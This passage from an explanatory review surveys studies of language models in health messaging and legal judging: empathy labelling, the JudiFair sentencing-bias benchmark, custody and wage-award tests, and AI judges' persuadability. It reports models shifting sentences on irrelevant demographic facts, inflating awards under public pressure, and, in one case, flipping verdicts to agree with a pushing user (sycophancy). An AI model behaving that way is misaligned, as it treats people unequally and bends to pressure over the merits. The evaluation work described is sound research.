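| The two people with each other | 76% | 69% |
| GPT-4o with the people, where they agreed on both labels | 81% | 83% |
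| Classifier trained on the people's labels | 92% | 87% |
| Classifier trained on GPT-4o's labels | 85% | 78% |
| Simple word-based classifier (logistic regression) | 84% | 80% |
| Always answering "applicable" | 52% | 53% |

Agreement between the two people was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52 for emotional reactions and 0.40 for interpretations, similar to values in other research on empathy. The cues also seem to help, since OpenAI's o1 model, given only a definition of each label, did much worse than the trained classifiers.

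The figures for GPT-4o and the classifiers are inflated because they leave out the messages that people found hardest to label. The comparison with GPT-4o covers only the 820 messages on which the two annotators agreed about both labels, and the classifiers' test used only messages with an agreed label, a little under 200 for each kind of empathy. An accuracy of 92% is therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier would handle the quarter of messages on which the annotators disagreed about emotional reactions, which a clinic would also receive.

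### Where the labels broke down

Implied distress caused much of the disagreement. One message described pain and the writer's menstrual cycle. The woman marked it as distressing uncertainty, while the man saw it as a factual request for a diagnosis. The first author reviewed 50 messages of this kind and found either reading reasonable in more than half.

The annotators lacked the medical knowledge needed to judge how serious a symptom is. GPT-4o marked 100 messages as describing serious symptoms when the annotators had not. The reviewer checked a sample of 25 of these messages and agreed with GPT-4o's label on 10, including one about complications after a liver transplant. Four were borderline. In the other 11, GPT-4o had overestimated the seriousness of vivid but minor complaints, such as a numb lip after dental problems.

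GPT-4o also tended to treat physical discomfort as emotional distress. Randhawa and colleagues suggest that its mostly Western training data may explain why it differed from the South Asian annotators. That is possible, but two annotators cannot represent a region, and the study had no Western annotators for comparison. GPT-4o may simply have matched cues too readily, especially as its instructions let it list several while the annotators usually chose one.

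The framework would not have solved either chatbot's problem by itself. It was designed for health queries, but if applied to "My mom died and I don't know what to do", it would probably label the message as needing an emotional reaction, which AVA's testers said they did not want. The annotators judged what a stranger seemed to need, which may differ from what that person wanted. With Tessa, a polite question about losing weight safely could look like routine health management and get "not applicable" on both labels. A writer who followed the labels would then leave out sympathy but still give the facts about losing weight, which were the dangerous part of the answer.

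It could be more useful for alerting doctors to a patient's fear that they might otherwise overlook. Randhawa and colleagues intend something close to this, since they insist that clinicians keep the final decision on when and how to express empathy.

### Standards for answers to legal problems

In *Good AI Legal Help, Bad AI Legal Help* (2023), Margaret Hagan of Stanford's Legal Design Lab proposed 22 criteria for judging a response to someone who describes a civil legal problem, such as a housing dispute, a debt or domestic violence. Legal aid lawyers, staff of court self-help centres and administrators of legal help websites then reviewed the criteria.

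These reviewers know what happens after someone follows an answer. A lawyer marking an exam can check whether a statement about eviction is correct, but court help desk staff have met tenants who understood the statement and still missed the deadline. However, professionals see only the people who reach them, and they may not know which phrases bother someone who has just lost a parent.

Hagan's later study, *Towards Human-Centered Standards for Legal Help AI* (2024), drew on interviews and design sessions with members of the public. Participants considered problems such as receiving an eviction notice, and discussed whether and how they would use an AI tool, what worried them and which interfaces they preferred. Hagan presents their views as a way to balance those of lawyers and officials. A court could combine the two approaches by having experts check the law and the next steps, and asking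 people with the problem to judge the wording. AVA's team did something similar, and users found the fault that the team's 91 questions were not designed to detect.

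## Criminal sentences and facts that should not matter

A public chatbot has to notice facts about its users, but an AI judge also has to disregard some facts about the people in a case. A theft sentence may depend on the value of the goods or an early confession, but it should not depend on the defendant's religion or the judge's savings.

In *LLMs on Trial* (2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Hu, Xue and colleagues tested whether extra-legal factors like these change the criminal sentences that 16 language models give. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026), a survey of legal tests, describes their collection of test cases, JudiFair, as the first large-scale benchmark of judicial fairness in language models.

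### One sentence changed at a time

JudiFair starts with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments from LEEC, an earlier collection in which legal experts had marked details that might have influenced the court. Hu and colleagues chose 65 factors, 25 about the crime and 40 about the court process, and split each set into factors that describe a person and factors that do not. The table gives examples from the four groups.

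| | Demographic | Non-demographic |
|---|---|---|
| The crime | Defendant's or victim's sex, ethnicity, schooling or religion | Season, time of day, city or countryside |
| The court process | Age, sex or wealth of the judge, prosecutor or defence lawyer | Level of court, online broadcast, restrictions before trial |

The 65 factors have 161 possible values between them, such as "male", "female" and "non-binary" for the defendant's sex. Writing each of the 1,100 cases with each value gives 177,100 versions.

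The researchers make each new version of a case by replacing one "trigger sentence". For example, a case describing a kidnapping and a knife attack might include the line "Defendant is male." The other two versions replace it with "Defendant is female." and "Defendant is non-binary." Everything else stays the same, as in the counterfactual tests of medical advice. The model receives one version at a time, so it can't identify which detail is being tested. The researchers prompt it to act as a judge who knows Chinese law and to reply with only the crime, the verdict, the type of sentence and its length in months.

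The trigger sentence sometimes contradicts the rest of the case, such as by placing a crime in a city when a later passage mentions a village. The prompt's instructions give the trigger sentence priority. This keeps the versions comparable, but it also draws attention to a detail that a real judgment would mention in passing or leave out. Chinese judgments don't normally record a prosecutor's sexual orientation, for example. For such factors, the test measures how pointing out the detail affects a model's response.

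The prompt tells the model that it is the judge, and some versions add that the presiding judge is a woman, a Buddhist or penniless. The model may treat these details as a description of the character it should play, which isn't quite the same as being biased for or against someone in the case.

### Why some cases had to come out

Some of the 65 factors matter legally in certain cases. For example, whether a defendant held public office can decide whether a payment was a bribe, so the researchers left out crimes committed in public office when they tested the effects of occupation and schooling. Chinese law also has special rules for defendants under 18 or over 75, so they tested only ages from 18 to 74. They applied similar limits to victims' ages, because courts can punish crimes against children and elderly people more severely.

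Without these exclusions, a model that followed the law would have looked biased. The total of 177,100 equals 1,100 times 161, so it seems to include the excluded versions, and the analysis must have used somewhat fewer.

JudiFair kept wealth in the tests for every crime, although its relevance is debatable. Some people would say that stealing food is less blameworthy for someone with no savings than for someone with a million yuan, the two levels of wealth JudiFair compares. A model that gives the poorer thief a shorter sentence counts as biased under JudiFair's definition, but a judge who sympathizes with the defendant might do the same.

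### Three measures of unfairness

The first measure, inconsistency, is how often a model's answer changes when only the trigger sentence changes:

inconsistency = Σ(w × p) ÷ Σw

For each factor, p is the share of cases in which the answer changed and w is the number of usable cases. Suppose that changing the defendant's sex changes the answer in 20% of 1,000 cases, and changing the defendant's occupation changes it in 5% of 500. The inconsistency is (1,000 × 0.20 + 500 × 0.05) ÷ 1,500, or 15%.

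The formula counts changes in either direction and doesn't subtract the variation between identical runs. Hu and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0. This reduces the variation but doesn't always remove it.

Bias, the second measure, is a consistent shift in one direction. The researchers estimated it with a regression for each factor:

ln(sentence + 1) = γ + Σ(α × value) + Σ(β × case) + ε

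Each case has its own β, which absorbs everything that stays the same between versions, including how serious the crime was. The coefficient α is the average effect of the changed detail, compared with a reference value such as "male". The last term, ε, is the variation left unexplained.

Because of the logarithm, α measures the proportional difference in sentence length. If a model sentences a burglar to 40 months when the defendant is described as a man and 44 when described as a woman, and a fraudster to 100 and 110 months, α is about 0.095 in both cases, which means the woman's sentence is roughly 10% longer.

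The third measure, imbalanced inaccuracy, asks whether a model's errors are larger for one group than another. It uses the same regression, but replaces the logarithm of the sentence with the gap between the model's sentence and the real one:

error = |model's sentence − court's sentence|

Hu and colleagues give an example in which the court sentenced both men and women to 150 months in prison, but a model gives men 100 months and women 200. The model is off by 50 months for each group, so a developer who checked only whether the errors were equally large would miss an obvious bias against women.

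Imbalanced inaccuracy partly repeats the bias measure, because the models usually gave sentences that were too long. If the court gave 50 months, and a model gives 100 to a man and 110 to a woman, the errors are 50 and 60 months. Anything that lengthens a sentence that is already too long also increases the error. This may explain why models with more biased factors also tended to have more factors with imbalanced errors.

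The court's sentence is also an imperfect standard. Only one version of each case really happened, so the researchers compare every version with the sentence the original defendant received. If the court was lenient because that defendant was a woman, the researchers treat her lenient sentence as the correct answer for the male version too.

### How many false alarms to expect

The regressions compare 96 values with a reference value, and each comparison is a separate statistical test. At the 10% significance level, a perfectly fair model would still produce about 9.6 false alarms. To decide whether a model has too many significant results for this explanation, the researchers used a binomial test (the paper calls it a Bernoulli test):

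p = Σ C(N, l) × τ^l × (1 − τ)^(N − l), for every l from k to N

N is the number of tests, τ is the significance level and k is the number of significant results. C(N, l) is the number of ways to choose l tests out of N. With N = 96 and τ = 0.1, the formula gives these chances:

| Significant results | Chance of at least this many from a fair model |
|---|---|
| 12 | 25% |
| 15 | 5.4% |
| 20 | 0.12% |

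The model LFM 40B had 12 significant results, which could easily have been luck. Mistral Small 3 had 23, which a fair model would reach about once in 17,000 tries.

The last exponent of the formula in *LLMs on Trial* is misprinted as L − l, and the paper never defines L. The correct exponent, N − l, appears in a later paper by some of the same researchers. The published p-values match the correct formula, so the error seems to be only in the printed formula.

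More seriously, the formula treats the 96 tests as independent, but they share the same judgments, and some also share a reference value. For example, the tests for Muslim, Buddhist and Christian defendants all use the sentences for atheists as the reference. If a model's sentences for atheists happen to be slightly low, all three results may be significant together. This makes large counts of significant results more common than the formula implies.

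Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 96 tests came in 32 groups of three and the tests in each group always agreed. A fair model would then produce 21 or more significant results 3.6% of the time, compared with 0.05% if the tests were independent. That would weaken the evidence against models with fairly low counts, such as Mistral Small 3. It would make little difference for Phi 4, which had significant effects for 39 of the 65 factors.

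### What the models did

Fifteen of the models ran at temperature 0. The table gives the results for seven of them, in order of how many factors had a significant effect.

| Model | Inconsistency | Biased factors (of 65) | Average error in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 | 17% | 39 | 48 |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 13% | 30 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 14% | 30 | 62 |
| GLM 4 Flash | 8% | 26 | 73 |
| DeepSeek R1-32B | 55% | 22 | 46 |
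| Mistral Small 3 | 19% | 19 | 70 |
| LFM 40B | 59% | 12 | 111 |

The paper gives the average inconsistency as over 15% in one sentence and around 18% in the next, but its figures for the 15 models average 20.6%. Without DeepSeek R1-32B and LFM 40B, the average is 15%. Those two models may just have had more random variation in their answers, since the measure can't separate that from a reaction to the changed detail.

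All the models except LFM 40B, 14 of the 15, were significantly biased according to the binomial test. Hu and colleagues got similar results when they converted life and death sentences into months, and when they excluded cases filed before 2014, a period when Chinese courts published judgments less consistently.

They report that demographic factors had significant effects much more often than non-demographic ones. Factors concerning the crime and factors concerning the court process had significant effects about equally often, in 39% and 40% of tests across the 15 models.

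Some statistically significant effects were small. GLM 4 gave defendants registered as residents of another province sentences about 1% longer, which adds roughly 18 days to a five-year term. Gemini Flash 1.5 gave women sentences about 11% longer than men's, or nearly seven extra months on the same term. The largest effect in the published lists came from LFM 7B, which cut sentences by about 40% when the judge had no savings. Gemini Flash 1.5 increased them by about 12% in the same situation.

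### Whether the models copied the courts

Hu and colleagues conclude that the models' biases tend to mirror those earlier studies found in real courts. They write that models generally treated women more leniently, and that defendants with an outside household registration tended to get longer sentences. The results in the paper's appendix support neither statement. The table shows how many models have a significant effect listed in the appendix.

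| Changed detail | Longer sentences | Shorter sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant is a woman | 6 models | 3 models |
| Defendant is from an ethnic minority | 2 | 6 |
| Defendant is registered in another province | 2 | 2 |
| Defendant has no savings | 1 | 8 |
| A high court hears the case, instead of a primary court | 11 | 0 |

The lists leave out some results, so the counts could change slightly, but only a large change would show general leniency towards women. The models also differ in the direction of their bias, so replacing one with another could turn harsher sentences for women into more lenient ones.

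The effect of the court's level is much more consistent. Hu and colleagues plausibly suggest that, because higher courts usually handle more serious crimes, a model that has read many judgments may associate those courts with longer sentences. But the facts of the crime are the same in every version, so the court's name should not affect the predicted sentence. A lawyer who used such a model to estimate a client's sentence might get a longer estimate just by naming a different court.

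### Why a larger or newer model did not help

Larger models were no less biased than smaller ones, and weak evidence suggested they were more inconsistent (p = 0.084). But the comparison covers a narrow range of sizes, because the largest model of known size that ran at temperature 0 had 72 billion parameters. DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion, ran only at temperature 1.

Release date made no significant difference either, but all the models came out between January 2024 and January 2025, which is too short a period to show much about progress, and all of them are now old. Country of origin didn't matter, at least between the Chinese and American models in the sample.

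Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced the number of biased factors. For Qwen2.5 72B, it fell from 30 to 12, while inconsistency rose from 14% to 60%. More random sentences make a consistent shift harder to detect even if it is still there, so the drop does not show that the model became fairer. The added randomness also makes a defendant's sentence depend more on chance.

### Accuracy and bias

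The more accurate models also tended to be more biased. Across the 15 models, the correlation between average error and the number of biased factors was −0.70. Hu and colleagues describe a possible trade-off in which models that learn the patterns in real judgments predict sentences better but also pick up the courts' prejudices.

This could happen if courts give women shorter sentences, because a model that predicts those sentences perfectly has to take sex into account. But the correlation is weak evidence that it did happen here, for several reasons.

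Much of the correlation comes from one model, LFM 40B, which had by far the largest average error (111 months) and the fewest biased factors (12). Without it, the correlation weakens to −0.42, which is no longer significant with 14 models. If Phi 4 is also removed, it weakens to −0.18.

Randomness could also produce the pattern without any trade-off. A model that gives erratic sentences will have large errors and biases that are hard to detect, so it will look inaccurate and fair. LFM 40B changed its answer in 59% of cases, which fits this explanation well. In the temperature experiment, randomness also masked bias within individual models.

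Similarly accurate models could also differ greatly in bias. DeepSeek R1-32B and Phi 4 had the two smallest average errors, at 46 and 48 months, but DeepSeek R1-32B was biased on 22 factors and Phi 4 on 39. The results for women are also evidence that the accurate models did not learn their biases from real courts, since learned biases should mostly run in the same direction as the courts'.

A better test of whether learning from court decisions increases bias would take one model, train it further on real judgments, and compare its accuracy and bias before and after. According to University of Cologne's *AI for China's Courts* (2026), China's Supreme People's Court built its Faxin model partly from a database of almost 160 million decisions. Running JudiFair on Faxin and on a similar model without that training would also test this much more directly.

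### Whether this was accurate but unfair

The models in *LLMs on Trial* were inaccurate, so the paper is a poor example of AI that is accurate but unfair. Their average error was about 65 months, or more than five years, and even the best model was off by nearly four years on average. For most defendants, errors this large would matter far more than a bias of a few percent.

Most of the largest errors were on the harsh side. The average percentage error was 219%, and an error can exceed 100% only if the model's sentence is more than twice the real one. The prompt may partly explain this, because it instructs the model to assume that any sentencing factor the case doesn't mention, such as surrender or remorse, does not exist. If a real court shortened a sentence for a reason that the case description left out, the model could not take that reason into account.

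Accuracy here also means agreement with past sentences, which isn't the same as applying the law correctly. JudiFair asks the model what sentence it would give as a judge, then scores how closely its answer matches the sentence another judge gave. A model that sentenced more fairly than the courts would therefore score lower on accuracy.

The study also does not compare its results with human decisions on the same cases. If Chinese judges changed 25% of their sentences when the season of the crime changed, an inconsistency of 15% would be an improvement. Irrelevant facts also influence human decisions. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* cites research on sexual assault trials in which the defendant's race and the parties' social status could sway verdicts regardless of the evidence.

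Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they used Chinese law and mostly small or medium-sized models that do not reason before answering. The one reasoning model whose results they discuss, from DeepSeek, did not have significantly fewer fairness problems. But the prompt asked every model for an answer without explanation, and the researchers did not test whether writing out the reasons or looking up the relevant law would help.

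### Newer models and a different question

*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) tested newer models on 697 scenarios, some of them about criminal justice. Each scenario presents two people from different groups, and the model either treats them equally or picks one. The researchers used a normative framing, about what should happen, and a descriptive framing, about what does happen. The table shows how often models gave unequal answers in criminal justice scenarios where the people differed only in race.

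| Model | Normative framing | Descriptive framing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 23% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 93% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0% | 100% |

In other scenarios, the two people also differed in sex, age or both. The normative answers were still equal, except for 5% of those from Mistral Large 3 in one group of scenarios.

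An unequal answer under the descriptive framing can be fair. If courts do punish one group more harshly, an answer that reflects this is correct, and GPT-5.5's constant answer of "equal" may be less accurate. Claude Opus 4.6 gave unequal answers to 93% of the descriptive questions about race and to none of the normative ones. This suggests that a model can describe a disparity without recommending it, which is a reason to doubt that accuracy requires sacrificing fairness.

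This doesn't show that these models would do well on JudiFair. When two people appear side by side and differ only in race, the purpose of the question is fairly obvious. In JudiFair, the model sees one defendant and gives a sentence in months, so a small bias can affect the number without the model making an explicit comparison. Only running newer models on JudiFair's cases would show whether they have improved.

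### Tools for testing other systems

*JustEva* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit that lets users run JudiFair through a web page, without any programming. The user chooses a model and a temperature, and the toolkit sends the cases to the model, collects its sentences and runs the regressions and binomial tests. It then shows the three measures in tables and charts. Users can also upload sentences from a model running on their own computers, or add new factors.

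Xue and colleagues demonstrated the toolkit on GLM 4, Qwen2.5 72B and Gemini Flash 1.5. The figures are identical to those in *LLMs on Trial*, so the demonstration adds no independent evidence about the models. The toolkit can detect a bias before a model is released, but it doesn't remove the bias. A developer outside China would need to build new cases and have lawyers decide which factors are irrelevant under local law.

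Neither JudiFair nor JustEva tests whether a model recognizes an unfair procedure. Some versions of the cases say that the trial was closed to the public or that the defendant had no lawyer. A model passes if it gives the same sentence either way, and the prompt gives it no way to object to the procedure. But a defendant without a lawyer may have had no real chance to answer the charge, and a good judge might want to deal with that before passing sentence.

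*Pro-Judice* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that more directly tests how well models align with procedural fairness, using criminal cases from China and the United States. The models' judgments of procedural fairness varied with the legal system the cases came from, with the model's design and version, and with the combination of model and cases. A court therefore can't assume that a model that performs well on American procedure will also perform well on Chinese procedure, or that an update will leave its judgments unchanged.

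## Custody, labour disputes and persuasive advocates

JudiFair changes facts about the people in a criminal case or about the court. Civil disputes raise the same problem, and a model's answer may also depend on public pressure or how well each side argues. Three studies tested these influences in a divorce, claims for unpaid wages and a set of hard appeals.

### A Czech divorce with and without names

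Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, wrote a scenario that a lay user might give a chatbot. A couple in Brno are divorcing and can't agree on the care of their two children. The parents are called Adam and Eve in one version and Parent1 and Parent2 in the other. The scenario ends by giving one parent one of nine problems, such as depression, heroin use, secret debts or violence towards the children. The model must apply Czech law and give the percentage of time the children should spend with each parent.

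Each model had 720 runs, covering two versions, nine problems and two parents, with 20 repeats of each combination. The four models gave 2,494 usable answers in 2,880 runs. The table shows the average share of care for the parent with the problem.

| Model | Adam | Parent1 | Eve | Parent2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4% | 32.8% | 35.4% | 31.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3% | 31.7% | 48.9% | 34.5% |
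| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5% | 27.3% | 33.0% | 30.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7% | 38.5% | 40.7% | 41.6% |

Every model gave Eve more time than Adam, by 3 to 18 percentage points. This gap does not isolate gender bias, because the researchers never swapped the parents' roles. Eve and Parent2 always took the parental leave, were three years younger and earned slightly less. A better comparison is Eve with Parent2 and Adam with Parent1, since only the names differ. The name "Eve" raised the parent's share of time by 14 points with Claude, 4 with GPT-5 nano and 3 with Gemini. It lowered the share by about 1 point with Llama, although the paper says that Eve exceeded the baseline in every model. The name "Adam" never lowered the share by as much as 2 points. These differences could understate the bias if the models treated Parent2 as the mother because that parent took leave.

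Nearly all of Claude's difference comes from three of the nine problems. When the parent had repeatedly hurt the children, Claude gave Eve 67% of the time and Parent2 3%. The shares were 68% and 30% for violence towards the other parent, and 60% and 38% for controlling the children's contacts. Eve's advantage over Parent2 averaged under 1 point across the other six problems.

It would be very odd for a model to give two-thirds of the time to a mother who regularly bruises her children. One possible explanation is that the script sometimes saved Adam's share as Eve's. If so, the 68% and 60% would really be 32% and 40%, close to Parent2's figures. This is speculation, and hard to check because the researchers generally did not keep the models' full answers.

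Harašta and colleagues call their evidence preliminary because they report only averages and standard deviations, without significance tests. They also leave the models' answers about child support for later work. The study used a single family and always introduced Adam first, so its results might not hold for other couples.

Its only human reference is a set of national statistics, which show that Czech courts in 2024 gave mothers sole custody in 64.5% of cases and gave custody to both parents in 27.4%. These figures cover families of every kind, so they don't show what a judge would decide for Adam and Eve. Real judgments also may not be a neutral standard. Scimex's *AI reveals gender bias in family courts* reports that researchers found gender stereotypes in an analysis of more than 2,500 Australian custody and parenting judgments.

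### Public anger in wage disputes

In *LLM Safety in Judicial AI* (AAAI 2026), Xie, He and colleagues tested whether public opinion changes how much money a model awards to workers. They took 10,000 Chinese labour judgments from 2019 to 2021 and removed the courts' reasoning and decisions. They first told five models, all now old, to decide what each employer owed by following labour law and ignoring outside influences. The models then decided again with information about public opinion.

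To create the pressure, the researchers collected 309,642 comments from the video platform Douyin. A classifier marked each comment as negative or not, and the researchers grouped the comments into five topics, such as income and employers. For each topic, they gave the models the number of comments, the share that were negative, the level of engagement and the average number of replies, but not the comments themselves. For example, 86% of the 27,670 comments on legal relations between workers and employers were negative. Such figures are not evidence of whether a particular employer paid a particular worker.

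The main measure compares the model's award with the court's:

change rate = (model's award − court's award) ÷ court's award

If the court awarded 10,000 yuan and the model 15,000, the rate is 0.5. The averages were:

| Model | Without opinion | With opinion |
|---|---|---|
| farui-plus | 0.85 | 2.87 |
| ChatGLM-4-9b | 1.26 | 1.46 |
| gemma-2-9b | 0.82 | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

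All five models awarded too much even without the opinion data. Adding the data raised DeepSeek's average excess only from 40% to 48%, but it raised the average for farui-plus, a model built for law, from 85% to 287%.

The figure for farui-plus depends heavily on elementary jobs, where its rate rose from 0.37 to 15.68. The overall rates are averages in which nine occupational groups count equally, regardless of how many cases each has. For farui-plus, the rate fell from 4.16 to 0.66 for service and sales jobs and rose from 0.45 to 1.36 on average across the other seven groups. The direction of the change is more convincing than its size, since the rate rose in 42 of the 45 combinations of model and occupation.

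Xie and colleagues also report a deviation ratio, which divides the error with opinion by the error without it. The ratio becomes very large when the error without opinion is close to zero. Suppose the court awards 10,000 yuan, and the model awards 10,010 without opinion and 11,000 with it. The ratio is 1,000 ÷ 10, or 100, although the model's award rose by less than 10%. The average ratio of 560 for farui-plus therefore does not mean that opinion made its typical error 560 times larger. A third measure, the inflation multiple, equals one plus the change rate with opinion.

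A more serious problem is that the opinion data replaced what the paper calls the "original judicial context" in the prompt, so the models may have awarded more partly because they had lost some of that context. A fairer test would keep the whole prompt and add either the opinion data or irrelevant figures of the same length.

Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, used this kind of control to test how emotional stories affect decisions in health, finance and education. In one case, a mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672 and needs 680. The prompt adds either a story of hardship or a neutral passage of similar length, such as one about a botanical garden. The correct answer is to refuse in both versions. Across eight models, the stories had almost no effect (Cohen's h = 0.003, or about 0.15 percentage points when approval rates are near 50%).

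The two results are compatible, because a credit threshold leaves no room for discretion, while Xie and colleagues deliberately chose a type of wage claim in which judges often exercise it. In a smaller study of civil cases, *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) also found an effect of opinion. When they added public pressure to the AI judge's role in simulated Chinese trials, the score for how closely its judgments matched real ones fell from 5.47 to 5.14. Using a weaker model to summarize the hearings lowered the score more, to about 5.0.

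The human reference in the labour study is the real court's award, which is much closer to the test than the Czech custody statistics. But nobody showed the judges the Douyin figures, so the comparison cannot show whether they would have resisted the pressure better.

### The same appeals with different advocates

The parties' arguments should affect the outcome of a worker's claim, unlike public opinion about employers in general, so a model that changes its answer after reading a good argument may be working correctly. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how much the result depends on who makes the argument.

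Suttle and Lillis chose 15 appeals from Ireland, the United States, and England and Wales. At least one judge had dissented in each, so competent lawyers could disagree about the answer. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides. In each trial, an AI judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument per side, each by a different advocate, and then named the winner. They tested 20 judge set-ups in 24,000 trials, and some of the set-ups used the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

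Because each advocate argued for either side at random, the merits of the cases should cancel out. For any pair of advocates, the researchers calculated:

persuadability = |wins for A − wins for B| ÷ (2 × number of trials)

If A wins 75 of 100 trials, the result is 50 ÷ 200, or 0.25. Adding 0.5 gives the stronger advocate's share of wins, 75%.

All 20 set-ups favoured the stronger advocates to a statistically significant degree. Averaged over all pairs, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time according to the paper, although the highest score in its results, 0.2008, corresponds to 70%. The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) repeats the 71% figure. These averages slightly overstate the stronger advocates' advantage, because with about 100 trials per pair, even a judge that tossed a coin would give one advocate about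 54% of the wins.

The table gives results for five of the set-ups. The last two columns come from smaller follow-up tests.

| AI judge | Stronger advocate wins, all pairs | Best advocate beats worst | Verdict changes when the order is reversed | Verdict changes after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 in the last two columns) | 61% | 67% | 11% | 7% |
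| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, without reasoning | 69% | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 58% | 82% |

The columns after the first two suggest that GPT-5 nano couldn't tell the arguments apart, although the first two make it look like one of the most independent judges. It changed its verdict in 58% of trials when the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. In the one-sided test, where the judge first decided without arguments and then read only an argument for the other side, GPT-5 nano switched 82% of the time. A low persuadability score is therefore a good sign only if the judge also gives stable answers.

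In the one-sided test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict 11% of the time when it saw the opposing argument in a fresh prompt, but 55% of the time when the argument came as a user's reply to its earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, but when two advocates argue opposite sides, the model has no single user to agree with.

### When a judge is too persuadable

The phrase "too persuadable" comes from press coverage, such as Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*. Suttle and Lillis are more careful in the paper, writing that there is no correct level of persuadability and that whether the effect is excessive is ultimately a political question. A hearing is pointless if the judge never changes their mind, but a judge who always follows the better speaker leaves the decision to the advocates.

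A 60% win rate for the stronger advocate means that, on the same facts and law, a party wins on average 60% of the time with that advocate and 40% with the weaker one, a difference of 20 percentage points. With DeepSeek as judge and the best advocate against the worst, the difference is about 80 points. Some of this may be legitimate, since a strong advocate can raise a point that the judge would otherwise have missed, but a system in which the side with the better advocate nearly always wins is hard to defend.

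To test whether advocates won on substance or style, the researchers gave some of them a summary of the arguments from the real appeal. This should help weak advocates if they lose because they miss good points. Advocates with the summary beat the same model without it in all eight comparisons, though most of the margins were small. Legal content therefore seems to matter, but the study can't show how much.

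Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on which was better in only 100, barely more than chance. Both rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the AI judges did. The AI judges also consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. The AI judges may be responding to features that lawyers don't value.

Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, argues that an easily persuaded AI judge would favour those who can afford the best advocates, human or AI. The American Arbitration Association already offers a service in which AI leads and a person reviews its output. Cheap AI advocates could narrow the gap, since a tenant without a lawyer might use the same model as the landlord's firm. But *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points out that people without lawyers often can't turn an emotional story into a usable legal claim, so they may get worse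 results from the same model.

### Three kinds of unfairness

The studies examined different kinds of unfairness, and each needs its own test.

| Kind of unfairness | Test that can detect it | Human reference in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal treatment by group | Change only the person's name or sex | National custody statistics |
| Yielding to a crowd | Add opinion data and change nothing else | Real awards in the same cases |
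| Advantage to the better-resourced party | Exchange the advocates | None for the verdicts; two law graduates compared arguments |

A test for one source of bias, whether the worker's sex, public opinion or the advocate, can miss the other two. If public anger doubled awards for both men and women, changing the worker's sex would not reveal its effect. Swapping the advocates between sides would not expose a bias against women, because each advocate would argue for both sides equally often. The fixed-effect regressions that Hu and colleagues used for criminal sentences could measure all three effects, but only if researchers varied the name, the opinion data and the advocate separately.

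The problems can also combine. Suppose that wives in divorce cases can usually afford less help than their husbands. An AI judge that follows the stronger advocate might then decide against wives more often, even if it gives identical answers when only the names change. A developer who tested only name changes would miss this disparity.

None of the three studies gave human judges the same test as the models. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) did make such a comparison, and sympathy swayed the human judges more than the model. Suttle acknowledges that nobody knows whether human judges are more or less persuadable than the models, and that finding out would require experiments on judges. Until someone runs them, a court can't tell whether a lawyer's skill would matter more before an AI judge than it does before a human one.

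## Sympathy and equity in decisions by AI judges

Researchers have given the same cases to human judges and to models to test the effect of sympathy, but not to test the effect of persuasive advocacy. The models generally followed the rule more closely than the judges did. Legal scholars disagree about whether this makes models better or worse judges.

The disagreement is an old one about formalism in human judges. In an example from *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), a non-formalist judge accepts an appeal because of the rule's purpose, the importance of access to the courts and the harshness of refusing it. Legal realists think such considerations often influence judges, even when their written opinions cite only the law.

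### A war crimes appeal with two defendants

In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran repeated an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges and later on 91 law students. The task was to decide an appeal based on the case of Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army's chief of staff. An international tribunal had convicted him of aiding war crimes by supporting the Bosnian Serb army that committed them. The legal question was whether the support had to be "specifically directed" at the crimes.

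The experiment changed two things. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. The precedent, a real decision in an earlier case, said either that specific direction was unnecessary, which supports the conviction, or that it was required, which supports overturning it. Formalists and realists should then tend to decide as follows:

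| | Precedent supports the conviction | Precedent supports overturning it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsympathetic defendant | Both uphold | Formalist overturns, realist upholds |
| Sympathetic defendant | Formalist upholds, realist overturns | Both overturn |

Posner and Saran ran each of the four versions 25 times with GPT-4o. The next table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. The paper mostly reports differences between the groups, and the percentages in the table follow from those differences.

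| Defendant | Precedent supports | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Conviction | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Unsympathetic | Conviction | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Sympathetic | Overturning | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Unsympathetic | Overturning | 72% | 88% | 61% |

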